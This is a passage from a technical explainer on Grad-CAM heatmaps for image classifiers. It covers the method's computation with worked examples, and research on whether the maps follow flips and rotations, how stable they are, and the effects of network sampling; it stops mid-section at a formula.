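# Grad-CAM under flips, rotations and recognition errors: how reliable the heatmaps are

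## What does a Grad-CAM map show, and how is it computed?

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, shows which parts of an image support an image-recognition network's output. Given a photograph and a class such as "dog", it produces a heatmap (or attribution map), an array of scores over the image that is usually drawn as a colour overlay. High scores mark the regions that count towards "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a technique that can be applied to a wide range of existing networks without altering or retraining them.

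Ten years later, Grad-CAM is still a default choice, especially in medical imaging. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that applied an explanation method to dental images, and its table lists Grad-CAM in 36 of them. For 17 of those 36, the table lists the evaluation of the maps as qualitative, with no measurement. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies of photographs, of which 47 used an explanation method and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) found that Grad-CAM and its variants were the most frequently used family of methods among 32 studies of three-dimensional scans.

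### Networks, feature maps and gradients

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers and outputs one number for each class it can recognise. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of numbers called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant, and small elsewhere. These sums, called activations, form a grid called a feature map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, also called channels. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps instead of to pixels, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer, and each cell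 of a deep feature map represents a sizeable patch of the image.

The last layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training sets the filters by adjusting them over many labelled images until the outputs match the labels.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. If raising one cell of a feature map by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to that cell is 2. A negative gradient means that the score falls as the cell's value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes these gradients for every cell in one backward pass. Grad-CAM therefore takes little computation, since it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

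### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks of one particular shape. In these networks the last convolutional layer leads straight into global average pooling, a step that replaces each feature map by a single number, its average over all cells. The class score is then a weighted sum of those numbers, with one learned weight $w_k^c$ for each feature map $k$ and class $c$. Applying the same weights to the feature maps cell by cell, before any averaging, gives the CAM map:

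$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$. The sum of $M_c$ over all positions equals the class score, apart from a constant factor, so a CAM map divides the score exactly among the regions of the image. The map also depends on the class. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the upper, round part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the lower, flat part.

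The method required changing the network. Many popular networks of the time ended in fully connected layers, where every cell of every feature map has its own connections to what follows, so no single weight ties a whole feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with global average pooling and trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images. Accuracy usually dropped by 1 to 2 percentage points. The drop was larger for AlexNet, an early and influential network. Its error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

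Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients instead, which exist whatever the final layers look like. Where CAM applies, the two methods give the same map up to a constant factor. With global average pooling over $Z$ cells, a small change in any cell of feature map $k$ changes the class score by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount, so the gradient at every cell, and therefore the average gradient, is $w_k^c/Z$. The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all feature maps, so it drops out when software rescales the map for display. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) makes the same point about constant factors in such formulas.

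In other networks the gradients differ from cell to cell, and their average is an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a partial linearisation, because it treats the class score as a linear function of the feature maps in the chosen layer. As a result, the cells of a Grad-CAM map, unlike those of a CAM map, need not add up to the class score. The advantage of Grad-CAM is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. On VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues report a classification error of 30.38% for the original network and 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM. The two methods located objects about equally well. Counting only the network's first guess, the localisation error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses allowed, it was 46.41% for Grad-CAM and 45.14% for CAM.

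### The computation

The user first picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer. A forward pass gives the layer's feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and the class score $y^c$, which Selvaraju and colleagues take before the softmax. Backpropagation gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to each cell $A^k_{ij}$, where $i$ and $j$ number the rows and columns. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a feature map produces that map's channel weight:

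$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\, \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

A positive weight marks a pattern that pushes the class score up, a negative weight one that pushes it down. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

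The result has the same small grid as the feature maps. Software then rescales its values, typically to between 0 and 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. The enlargement often uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres by blending the neighbouring values.

The arithmetic fits in a small table. Suppose a layer has just two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, with these invented values:

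| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradients for map 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| After the ReLU | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients for map 1 add up to 2, so its channel weight is 2/4 = 0.5. The gradients for map 2 add up to −1, so its weight is −1/4 = −0.25. The top right cell of the weighted sum is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the bottom right cell is 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Dividing by the largest remaining value, 2, gives the last row.

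The bottom left cell is zero in the Grad-CAM map because neither pattern occurs there, even though its gradient in map 1 is 0.6, higher than the 0.4 at the top right. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, so they determine only how much that feature map counts as a whole. Positions in the Grad-CAM map come from the feature maps alone. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, blame this averaging for coarse maps that miss small or low-contrast features.

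Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. In their test using one crop of each image, the localisation error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Replacing the average gradient with the maximum barely changed the error (59.96%).

### Choices that change the picture

Choosing a different class changes the gradients but not the feature maps. If a second class in the worked example had channel weights of −0.25 and 0.5, the map would be 0, 0.25, 0, 1, and the hot spot would move from the top left corner to the bottom right. Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, even one to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but VGG-16 then assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and one near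 $10^{-20}$ to "boxer", the dog's breed. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still fell on the dog and the cat. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such tampering. It also means that a map centred on an object is no evidence that the network recognised the object.

Grad-CAM is usually computed at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to whole parts of objects but still keep a spatial layout. Heatmaps from shallower layers of VGG-16 located the cat progressively worse. In a 200-layer ResNet (a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers), the heatmaps failed to find the right animal once Selvaraju and colleagues moved back to layers with a different grid size. Choosing a layer is harder in vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information among all of them. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM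 for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or closely related methods to these networks, although Grad-CAM was formulated for convolutional ones. Several parts of a transformer could serve as the feature map, each giving the heatmap a different mathematical meaning, and most of the papers do not fully explain how they adapted the method.

Deeper layers have lower spatial resolution. VGG's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells. For ResNet-50 on an image 224 pixels wide and high, *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018) lists a final stage of 2,048 feature maps, each with 7 by 7 cells. A Grad-CAM map from that stage has 49 values, one for every square of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation produces the smooth contours in the published picture. If the peak shifts by one cell, the hot spot moves by a seventh of the image's width. Thin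 objects can disappear from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed the frames of bicycles, and they suspected that the 14 by 14 grid was the cause. Zhou and colleagues likewise thought that a 7 by 7 grid kept GoogLeNet from locating objects accurately. When they rebuilt it with a 14 by 14 grid, its top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, though they had changed other layers as well.

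Rescaling is easy to overlook because it comes after the formulas. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives two common ways to rescale CAM maps: dividing by the largest value, or subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range. Both treat each image separately, so the rescaled map no longer shows how large the original values were. An image whose weighted sum is 0.2, 0.05, 0 and −0.1 would produce the same picture as the worked example, whose values are ten times as large. A single extreme cell can also push all the others towards the bottom of the colour scale.

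Weak maps of this kind occur in practice. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports Grad-CAM values very close to zero where the network's output approaches 1, because the output levels off there and the gradients vanish. Such a map stays dark if the software adds a small constant to the divisor; otherwise it fills the whole colour range and looks like any other. This is a reason to take the score before the softmax, since logits do not level off at 1 as probabilities do. However, Sahar and colleagues use the probability after the softmax in their own variant.

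One remedy is to rescale all the maps in a set by the same value, so that a faint map looks faint. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends the 99th percentile over the set, which a few outliers cannot distort. It illustrates this with layer-wise relevance propagation, a different attribution method, but the arithmetic would be the same for Grad-CAM.

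### Invariance and equivariance

Invariance and equivariance are the standard terms for two ways a heatmap might be expected to behave when the image changes. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. For example, the number of coins on a tray stays the same when the tray is rotated. Equivariance means that the output changes in the same way as the input. For example, rotating a page on a photocopier's glass also rotates the picture on the copy. In symbols, for a transformation $T$, a function $f$ is invariant if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ and equivariant if $f(T(x)) = T(f(x))$.

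Flipping a photograph of a dog left to right should leave the class label unchanged (invariance) and move the heatmap with the dog (equivariance). In the worked example, the finished map should change from 1, 0.25, 0, 0 to 0.25, 1, 0, 0. Neither formula guarantees this, because Grad-CAM recomputes the feature maps and gradients from the flipped image, and a network can reach the same label through different activations.

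## Why test the map on transformed images as well as the original?

Nobody can mark a single heatmap right or wrong, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. If a person outlines the dog in a photograph, the outline shows where the dog is, but the network may have used the lead or the lawn. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, point out that a true answer would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision, and people compute heatmaps because they lack that knowledge. ("Saliency" is another word for attribution.)

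Comparing the heatmaps of an original image and a transformed copy can reveal faults without a reference map known to be correct. The comparison uses label-preserving transformations, which change an image but not its correct class. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows the same dog after a left-to-right flip, so the second heatmap should be a mirror image of the first. A mismatch reveals a fault, although two maps that match as expected may both be wrong.

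### What the map should do

After an image is transformed, the map should give importance to the same part of the object as before. Geometric transformations, such as flips and rotations, move pixels, so the map should move with them. Photometric transformations change pixel values without moving anything, so the map should stay where it is. Tětková and Hansen make this distinction in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, where they expect the map to move correspondingly after a rotation, translation or scaling and to stay the same after a change of brightness, hue or saturation.

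For geometric transformations, this expectation is equivariance, as defined in the previous section. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires it to hold only approximately. For example, a Grad-CAM map whose cells each cover 32 by 32 pixels cannot exactly follow a five-pixel shift.

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, split equivariance into two requirements. After an image is transformed, the map should highlight the same evidence, and the highlight should move with that evidence. Suppose the original map highlights a dog's head at the top left, and a flip moves the head to the top right. The new map fails the first requirement if it highlights the tail instead, and the second if it still highlights the top left corner.

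### Four possible outcomes

The test also has to record the prediction, because when the prediction changes, the evidence behind it may well have changed too. *COSE* (2023) therefore measures both consistency, which requires the same explanation for images with the same classification, and sensitivity, which requires different explanations for images with different classifications. The combined score is high only when a method does well on both. Consistency alone would give a high score to a method that highlights the centre of every image, since a central blob looks the same after any flip or quarter turn.

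Combining the two questions gives four cases:

| | Map stays on the same part of the object | Map changes to another part |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction unchanged** | The expected result. It fits a network that uses the same evidence, but a map that ignores the network would also pass. | Ambiguous. The network may now use other evidence, or the method may misreport unchanged evidence. |
| **Prediction changed** | A possible warning that the map does not respond to the decision. The network may also have read the same region differently. | Plausible, since a new answer may rest on new evidence. Either map could still be wrong. |

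*COSE* penalizes a method when the prediction changes but the map does not, which can be too harsh. If the model labels a husky correctly but calls the flipped image a "wolf", both predictions may depend on the animal's face, and a coarse Grad-CAM grid could show the same hot spot for each. The result also depends on which class the user picks for the second map. A map for "wolf" shows the support for the new prediction, while a map for "husky" shows whether the support for the old one has moved.

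When the map moves but the prediction doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret because two different causes would produce similar maps. Jiao and colleagues argue that after a flip or rotation, a network can keep its predicted class but start relying on a different or irrelevant region instead of the object. A faithful map should show that shift, and forcing it back onto the object would hide a real weakness of the network. Alternatively, the network may still use the dog's ears and snout while the method's arithmetic puts the hot spot elsewhere.

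A researcher can separate the explanations by checking directly what the network uses, for example by covering a region of the image and measuring the change in the class score. The researcher can also look for a transformation that provably leaves the network's internal computation unchanged.

### A shift that cancels out

Kindermans and colleagues built such a case. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network, identical to the first except for the biases in its first layer. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. If a neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and $m$ is the shift added to the image $x$, the new bias is $b - w^T m$, and the shift cancels:

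$$w^T(x+m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

The first layer therefore produces the same numbers in both networks, and so does every later layer. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Any difference between their maps must come from the attribution method.

Raw gradients with respect to the pixels gave identical maps for the two networks, as did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods that trace which input patterns activate the neurons. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave different maps, because the shift had changed those values. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its maps were identical when the reference was set to the darkest value in the data, which shifts with the data, but different when the reference was all zeros.

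Kindermans and colleagues then used a hand-drawn cat to make the shift. The network's predictions stayed the same, but several methods showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. Integrated Gradients did so with either reference image.

Input invariance means that a map should be as sensitive to a transformation as the network is. Despite the name, the map should change if the transformation changes what the network does.

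Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer, and their network had none. The derivation suggests that Grad-CAM would pass a version of this test on a convolutional network, because it uses only feature maps and gradients from inside the network. These would be identical for the original and shifted images, provided that any padding shifted by the same amount. Passing would be little evidence of reliability under flips, because a flipped image produces new activations and no change of bias cancels the difference.

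### Similar images, similar maps

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) set a looser requirement than exact cancellation, which is that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They reason that an explanation of one image should remain roughly valid for similar images, because otherwise nobody could use it to predict what the network will do with a slightly different image.

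They measure stability with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a standard mathematical bound on how steeply a function can change:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the map for image $x$, written as a list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the neighbour $x'$ may differ from $x$. The fraction is the change in the map per unit of change in the image, and a search looks for the neighbour that makes it largest. A high value means the map is unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give no ideal value and use the measure only to compare methods.

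In one of their examples, a ResNet classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. After a barely visible change, the probability was 0.7307, yet the map of raw gradients looked very different. They had searched for a change that would disturb the map, so the example shows a bad case, not a typical one. But in their companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), even minimal white noise visibly altered the maps of popular methods. Ghorbani and colleagues showed more generally that tiny, deliberately chosen changes can drastically alter attribution maps without changing the label. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite Grad-CAM but did not test it.

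Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether a map should be stable when the network itself is not. Suppose a network relies on the dog and also on specks in the background, and the specks affect the output for one image but not for the next. An engineer tracing the output back to its causes needs the map to show the specks when they matter. Someone who wants to learn which features distinguish the class needs a map of the features the network uses consistently. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest, the map may have to be more stable than the network. Whether a change in the map is a defect therefore depends partly on what the map is used for.

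Their measure does not extend to flips. A flip changes many pixel values at once, so the flipped photograph is usually far from the original under the formula, even though a person sees the same dog.

### Scores and guarantees for flips and rotations

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) deals with large but orderly changes of this kind, which it describes using symmetry groups. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. A left-to-right flip and doing nothing form a group of two. Quarter turns and reflections together form a group of eight. A crop can't belong to such a group because no transformation can restore the discarded pixels.

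For a group $G$ with $|G|$ members and an explanation $e(x)$ of image $x$, they define two scores:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_G(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\,[\,e(gx),\; e(x)\,]$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\,[\,e(gx),\; g\,e(x)\,]$$

The similarity function $s$ is cosine similarity for heatmaps and the share of matching entries for explanations made of categories. Cosine similarity equals 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other, so a map's overall strength does not affect the score. A score of 1 means the explanation is exactly invariant or equivariant for that image. Heatmaps need the equivariance score, which generalises an earlier self-consistency score by Wang and Wang. The invariance score suits explanations without a spatial layout, such as a ranking of the training images that influenced a prediction.

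The map from the previous section's worked example, with values 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, shows why the choice of score matters. After a flip, the map should be 0.25, 1, 0 and 0. If it stays the same instead, the cosine similarity between the actual and expected maps is 0.5/1.0625, or about 0.47. The equivariance score averages this with the similarity for the untransformed image, which is always 1, giving about 0.74. The invariance score would be a perfect 1, even though the map did not move with the dog.

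Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove when an explanation must behave as expected. In each proof, they assume that the network's output is exactly invariant under the group.

| Type of explanation | Expected behaviour | Further conditions for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from gradients with respect to the input | Equivariance | The transformation only rearranges pixels, and any reference image looks the same after it |
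| Heatmap from replacing parts of the input | Equivariance | The same two conditions |
| Importance of training examples, from the training loss | Invariance | None |
| Importance of training examples, from internal activations | Invariance | The activations are themselves invariant |
| Presence of human concepts, such as "vehicle" | Invariance | The activations are themselves invariant |

If flipping an image never changes the network's output, then brightening a pixel in the flipped image has the same effect as brightening its mirror counterpart in the original, so the raw gradients must flip with the image. Integrated Gradients also needs a reference image that looks the same after a flip, such as a black one. Gradient Shap uses random references, which do not meet this condition. For five shifted clothing images, its maps had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.21 with the expected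 maps, although the shifts did not change the network's output. The guarantees for heatmaps do not cover brightness changes, because these alter pixel values instead of rearranging them.

Exact invariance is a demanding assumption because it must hold for every image, not only the pair under test. A gradient describes how the score changes around an image, so two images can have the same score and different gradients. Crabbé and van der Schaar observed this in networks whose design strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant while the gradients lost their equivariance. Similarly, networks trained on randomly shifted data were almost invariant to shifts, but their heatmaps followed the shifts much less reliably. An unchanged prediction, even with an unchanged probability, is therefore weak evidence that a gradient-based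 map will move correctly.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested six heatmap methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient Shap, DeepLift, Feature Ablation, Feature Permutation and Feature Occlusion. They did not test Grad-CAM. Their proofs as written don't cover it either, because Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to feature maps instead of pixels.

They also compared their equivariance score with sensitivity, a measure of how much a map changes under small perturbations. This measure is unrelated to the sensitivity that *COSE* rewards. On heartbeat recordings, the correlation between equivariance and sensitivity scores ranged from −0.23 to −0.62 across five methods. Maps that were unstable under small perturbations tended to follow shifts less well, but the link was too weak for one test to replace the other.

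### Where the expectation fails

The test works only if the transformation preserves the label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a change in both the prediction and the map would be correct. Mirroring a chest X-ray changes medical information, because the heart normally lies towards the patient's left and the mirrored image resembles that of a person whose heart lies on the right. Photometric changes can also alter the label, as when a shift in hue makes a ripe tomato look unripe. Tětková and Hansen exclude all transformations that would change the true label.

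Transforming an image can remove some of the evidence for its label even when the label stays the same. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves gaps in the corners of the new image. Tětková and Hansen fill these gaps with black pixels and compare the maps only where both images show the same content. That makes the comparison fairer, but the network still receives a different picture. If the rotation cuts off a dog's head, for example, a map that moves to the body may be right.

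Unusual views are also a problem, because a network trained on upright dogs may recognise an upside-down one by different features. Small rotations and modest changes in brightness are easier to justify, particularly for chest X-rays, because they resemble the variation between ordinary images and seldom change the diagnosis.

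## Why does the map change when the image is flipped or rotated?

Grad-CAM computes the heatmap for a flipped or rotated image from scratch, so the heatmap follows the object only if the network processes both versions in matching ways. The heatmap will follow the object if the feature maps flip or rotate with the image and the layers that turn them into a class score give the same score for the original and transformed feature maps. Ordinary networks meet both conditions only approximately.

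### When the map follows the image

Take a left-to-right flip $T$. If every filter looks the same in a mirror, each feature map of the flipped photograph is simply the mirror image of the original one. But networks also need one-sided filters, such as a detector for heads that face left. On the flipped photograph this detector barely responds, and a detector for right-facing heads responds in its place. The two channels swap roles. If $\sigma(k)$ is the channel that takes over from channel $k$, the first condition is:

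$$A^{\sigma(k)}(Tx) = T A^k(x)$$

In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl (2023) give the matching condition for a layer's filters, which is that mirroring all of them must produce the same filters in a different order.

For the second condition, suppose that mirroring the feature maps and swapping the partner channels never changes the class score, whatever values the maps hold. Raising a cell in the mirrored maps then has the same effect as raising its counterpart in the original ones, so the gradients move and swap just as the feature maps do. Averaging the gradients over the cells removes their positions and leaves equal weights for partner channels:

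$$\alpha^c_{\sigma(k)}(Tx) = \alpha^c_k(x)$$

Putting the two results into the Grad-CAM formula gives equivariance:

$$L^c(Tx) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_{\sigma(k)}(Tx)\, A^{\sigma(k)}(Tx)\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k(x)\, T A^k(x)\right) = T L^c(x)$$

The order of the channels does not matter because the sum runs over all of them, and flipping before or after the ReLU gives the same result because the ReLU acts on each cell separately. The same argument applies to quarter turns. It holds only approximately for a rotation by 30 degrees, since the rotated cells no longer line up with the grid.

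The class score can stay unchanged even when the conditions do not hold. Bökman and Kahl give a tiny network as an example. Its first layer uses only one of two inputs, and its second layer multiplies the result by zero. Swapping the inputs therefore never changes the output, even though the first layer does not respond symmetrically.

They also describe a more realistic case, in which the important features occur in several orientations in every image. For example, a network might recognise owls by a wing pointing left, in photographs that always show both wings. After a flip, the other wing points left, so the score stays the same. The hot spot stays on the left side of the picture and now covers the other wing. The map correctly shows which wing the network used, even though it did not follow the owl.

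### The same score from a different place

In many networks, including ResNet-50, only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. The class score is then

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $b^c$ is a constant, the bias of the class. As the first section showed, each channel weight is then $w^c_k/Z$, which training fixes at the same value for every image. If a Grad-CAM map from the last stage of ResNet-50 fails to follow a flip, the gradients are not to blame for any image-to-image variation, because there is none. The second condition shrinks to a requirement that partner channels have equal class weights.

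Before the ReLU, the map divides the class score, minus its bias, among the cells, much as a CAM map does:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c - b^c$$

If a flip leaves the score unchanged, it also leaves this total unchanged, but the total can be distributed across the cells in any way. An unchanged probability doesn't even guarantee an unchanged total, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Every logit can rise by the same amount, which raises the map's total but leaves all the probabilities the same.

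A small invented example shows how much the map can change. A network has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, one detecting a dog's head and the other its tail. Both have a class weight of 1, and the bias is zero. To keep the numbers round, the network sums the cells instead of averaging them, so each channel's Grad-CAM weight is also 1. The Grad-CAM map is then the sum of the two feature maps.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Class score |
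|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1 (head) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (tail) | 1.5 |
| Mirror image of that map | 0 | 1 (head) | 0.5 (tail) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Actual map of the flipped photograph | 0 | 0.5 (head) | 1 (tail) | 0 | 1.5 |

The head filter matches heads facing left better than heads facing right, so its response falls from 1 to 0.5 when the image is flipped. The tail filter matches the mirrored tail better, so its response rises from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel in the score, but the map's peak moves from the head to the tail.

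Grad-CAM's arithmetic is correct here, since the head contributes 0.5 to the second score and the tail contributes 1. The instability comes from the filters, and someone who looked only at the label or the score would miss it.

### Which transformations the feature maps follow

Marcos, Volpi and colleagues (2018), in *Land cover mapping at very high resolution with rotation equivariant CNNs*, explain that shifting an image moves its small neighbourhoods without changing their contents, so a convolution filter produces the same numbers in new places, apart from effects at the border. Rotating the image, however, changes the contents of each neighbourhood. For example, a filter for horizontal edges no longer detects them after a quarter turn has made them vertical.

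A network can learn the missing partner filters by training on flipped or rotated copies of images (data augmentation). With enough capacity, it can become approximately equivariant, but Marcos and colleagues note that it has to learn each orientation of a filter separately. For horizontal flips, each filter needs only one mirrored partner, and Bökman and Kahl describe flipped copies as a standard part of training for image classification. Upside-down photographs are much rarer in ordinary training sets.

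Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, measured how transforming an image affects the feature maps in AlexNet. They added a layer that moved the cells of the feature maps to undo the transformation and then mixed the channels, and trained it to restore correct classification. Next they counted the channels that needed no mixing. These channels, which they call invariant, keep their roles after the transformation, although their feature maps still move with the image.

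| Transformation | Classification error on transformed images | Channels in the last convolutional layer that needed no mixing | Error with the extra layer at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 44% | 99.61% | 44% |
| Vertical flip | 75% | 18.36% | 51% |
| Quarter turn | 75% | 21.88% | 53% |

The error on untransformed images was 43%. After a vertical flip or a quarter turn, the extra layer brought the error down to about 50%, so the feature maps still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object. But that information had moved to other channels, and Grad-CAM has no such layer to move it back.

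Under horizontal flips, the share of channels that kept their roles was 54.17% in the first layer and 51.17% in the second, then rose steadily to 99.61% in the fifth. Under vertical flips, the share fell from 55.21% to 18.36%. A map from a late layer should therefore follow a horizontal flip better than one from an early layer, but this may not hold for vertical flips.

AlexNet is an old network, and Lenc and Vedaldi judged the channels by their effect on classification. They accepted a channel as unmixed if the error rose by no more than 5% overall, so the feature maps may not have matched cell by cell.

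Bökman and Kahl tested newer networks, but only with horizontal flips. They compared the logits for an image and its mirror image, dividing the distance between the two logit vectors by their average length. On CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), VGG11, a small relative of VGG-16, had a relative error of 0.282 after training with random flips and 0.410 without them. Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different standard recipes had errors of 0.228 and 0.284. Even with flips in training, mirroring an image changed the logits as a whole by roughly a quarter of their size. In a network like ResNet-50, a change in a class score also changes the total of the Grad-CAM map for that class.

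In a second experiment, Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter of a ResNet-50, reordered the channels to match the originals as closely as possible, and averaged the mirrored and original weights. If each filter had an exact mirrored partner, averaging would change nothing. Accuracy instead fell by 2.9 percentage points with one training recipe and 4.4 with the other. In earlier work, averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s lowered accuracy by 20 points. So when an image is flipped horizontally, the channels in these networks nearly, but not exactly, swap roles.

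Large rotations are harder for networks to handle. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.00% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 48.10% when averaged over the upright images and copies rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. A network that often fails to recognise a rotated object is unlikely to produce feature maps that simply rotate with the image.

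These measurements suggest that horizontal flips should disturb Grad-CAM maps less than vertical flips or large rotations, at least in networks trained on ordinary photographs with random flips. The ranking could differ for satellite images or tissue slides, which have no natural upright position and which researchers often rotate during training.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) found that the internal invariance of convolutional networks depended on the dataset and the transformation but hardly on the random starting weights, so results for one collection of images may not carry over to another. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) found that augmentation, convolutions and smaller model capacity all increased the equivariance that networks learned, and that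 equivariance to shifts correlated with accuracy on ImageNet.

### Sampling grids, padding and black corners

Even perfectly symmetric filters would not guarantee that the map flips or rotates with the image, because networks also shrink their feature maps. They usually do this with a stride of 2, so a filter or pooling window skips every other position.

*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the problem with the row 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Keeping the larger number of each pair in turn gives 1, 3, 5. If the row moves by one place, the same operation gives 2, 4, 6, and no shift of the first list produces the second. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) credits Azulay and Weiss with showing that this kind of subsampling breaks equivariance to shifts because it ignores the sampling theorem, which states how close together samples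 must be to capture a pattern of a given fineness. When the samples are too far apart, the result depends on where they fall. Edixhoven and colleagues cite Zhang's 2019 work on shift-invariant networks for the same effect.

Flips and quarter turns cause trouble when the sampling positions do not line up afterwards. Suppose a pooling layer with windows two cells wide receives the row 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. It returns 3 and 4, and the final 5 has no partner, so the layer drops it. The flipped row is 5, 1, 4, 1, 3, and the layer returns 5 and 4 where the mirror image would be 4 and 3. Edixhoven and colleagues prove that the positions line up after a quarter turn only if

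$$(i - k) \bmod s = 0$$

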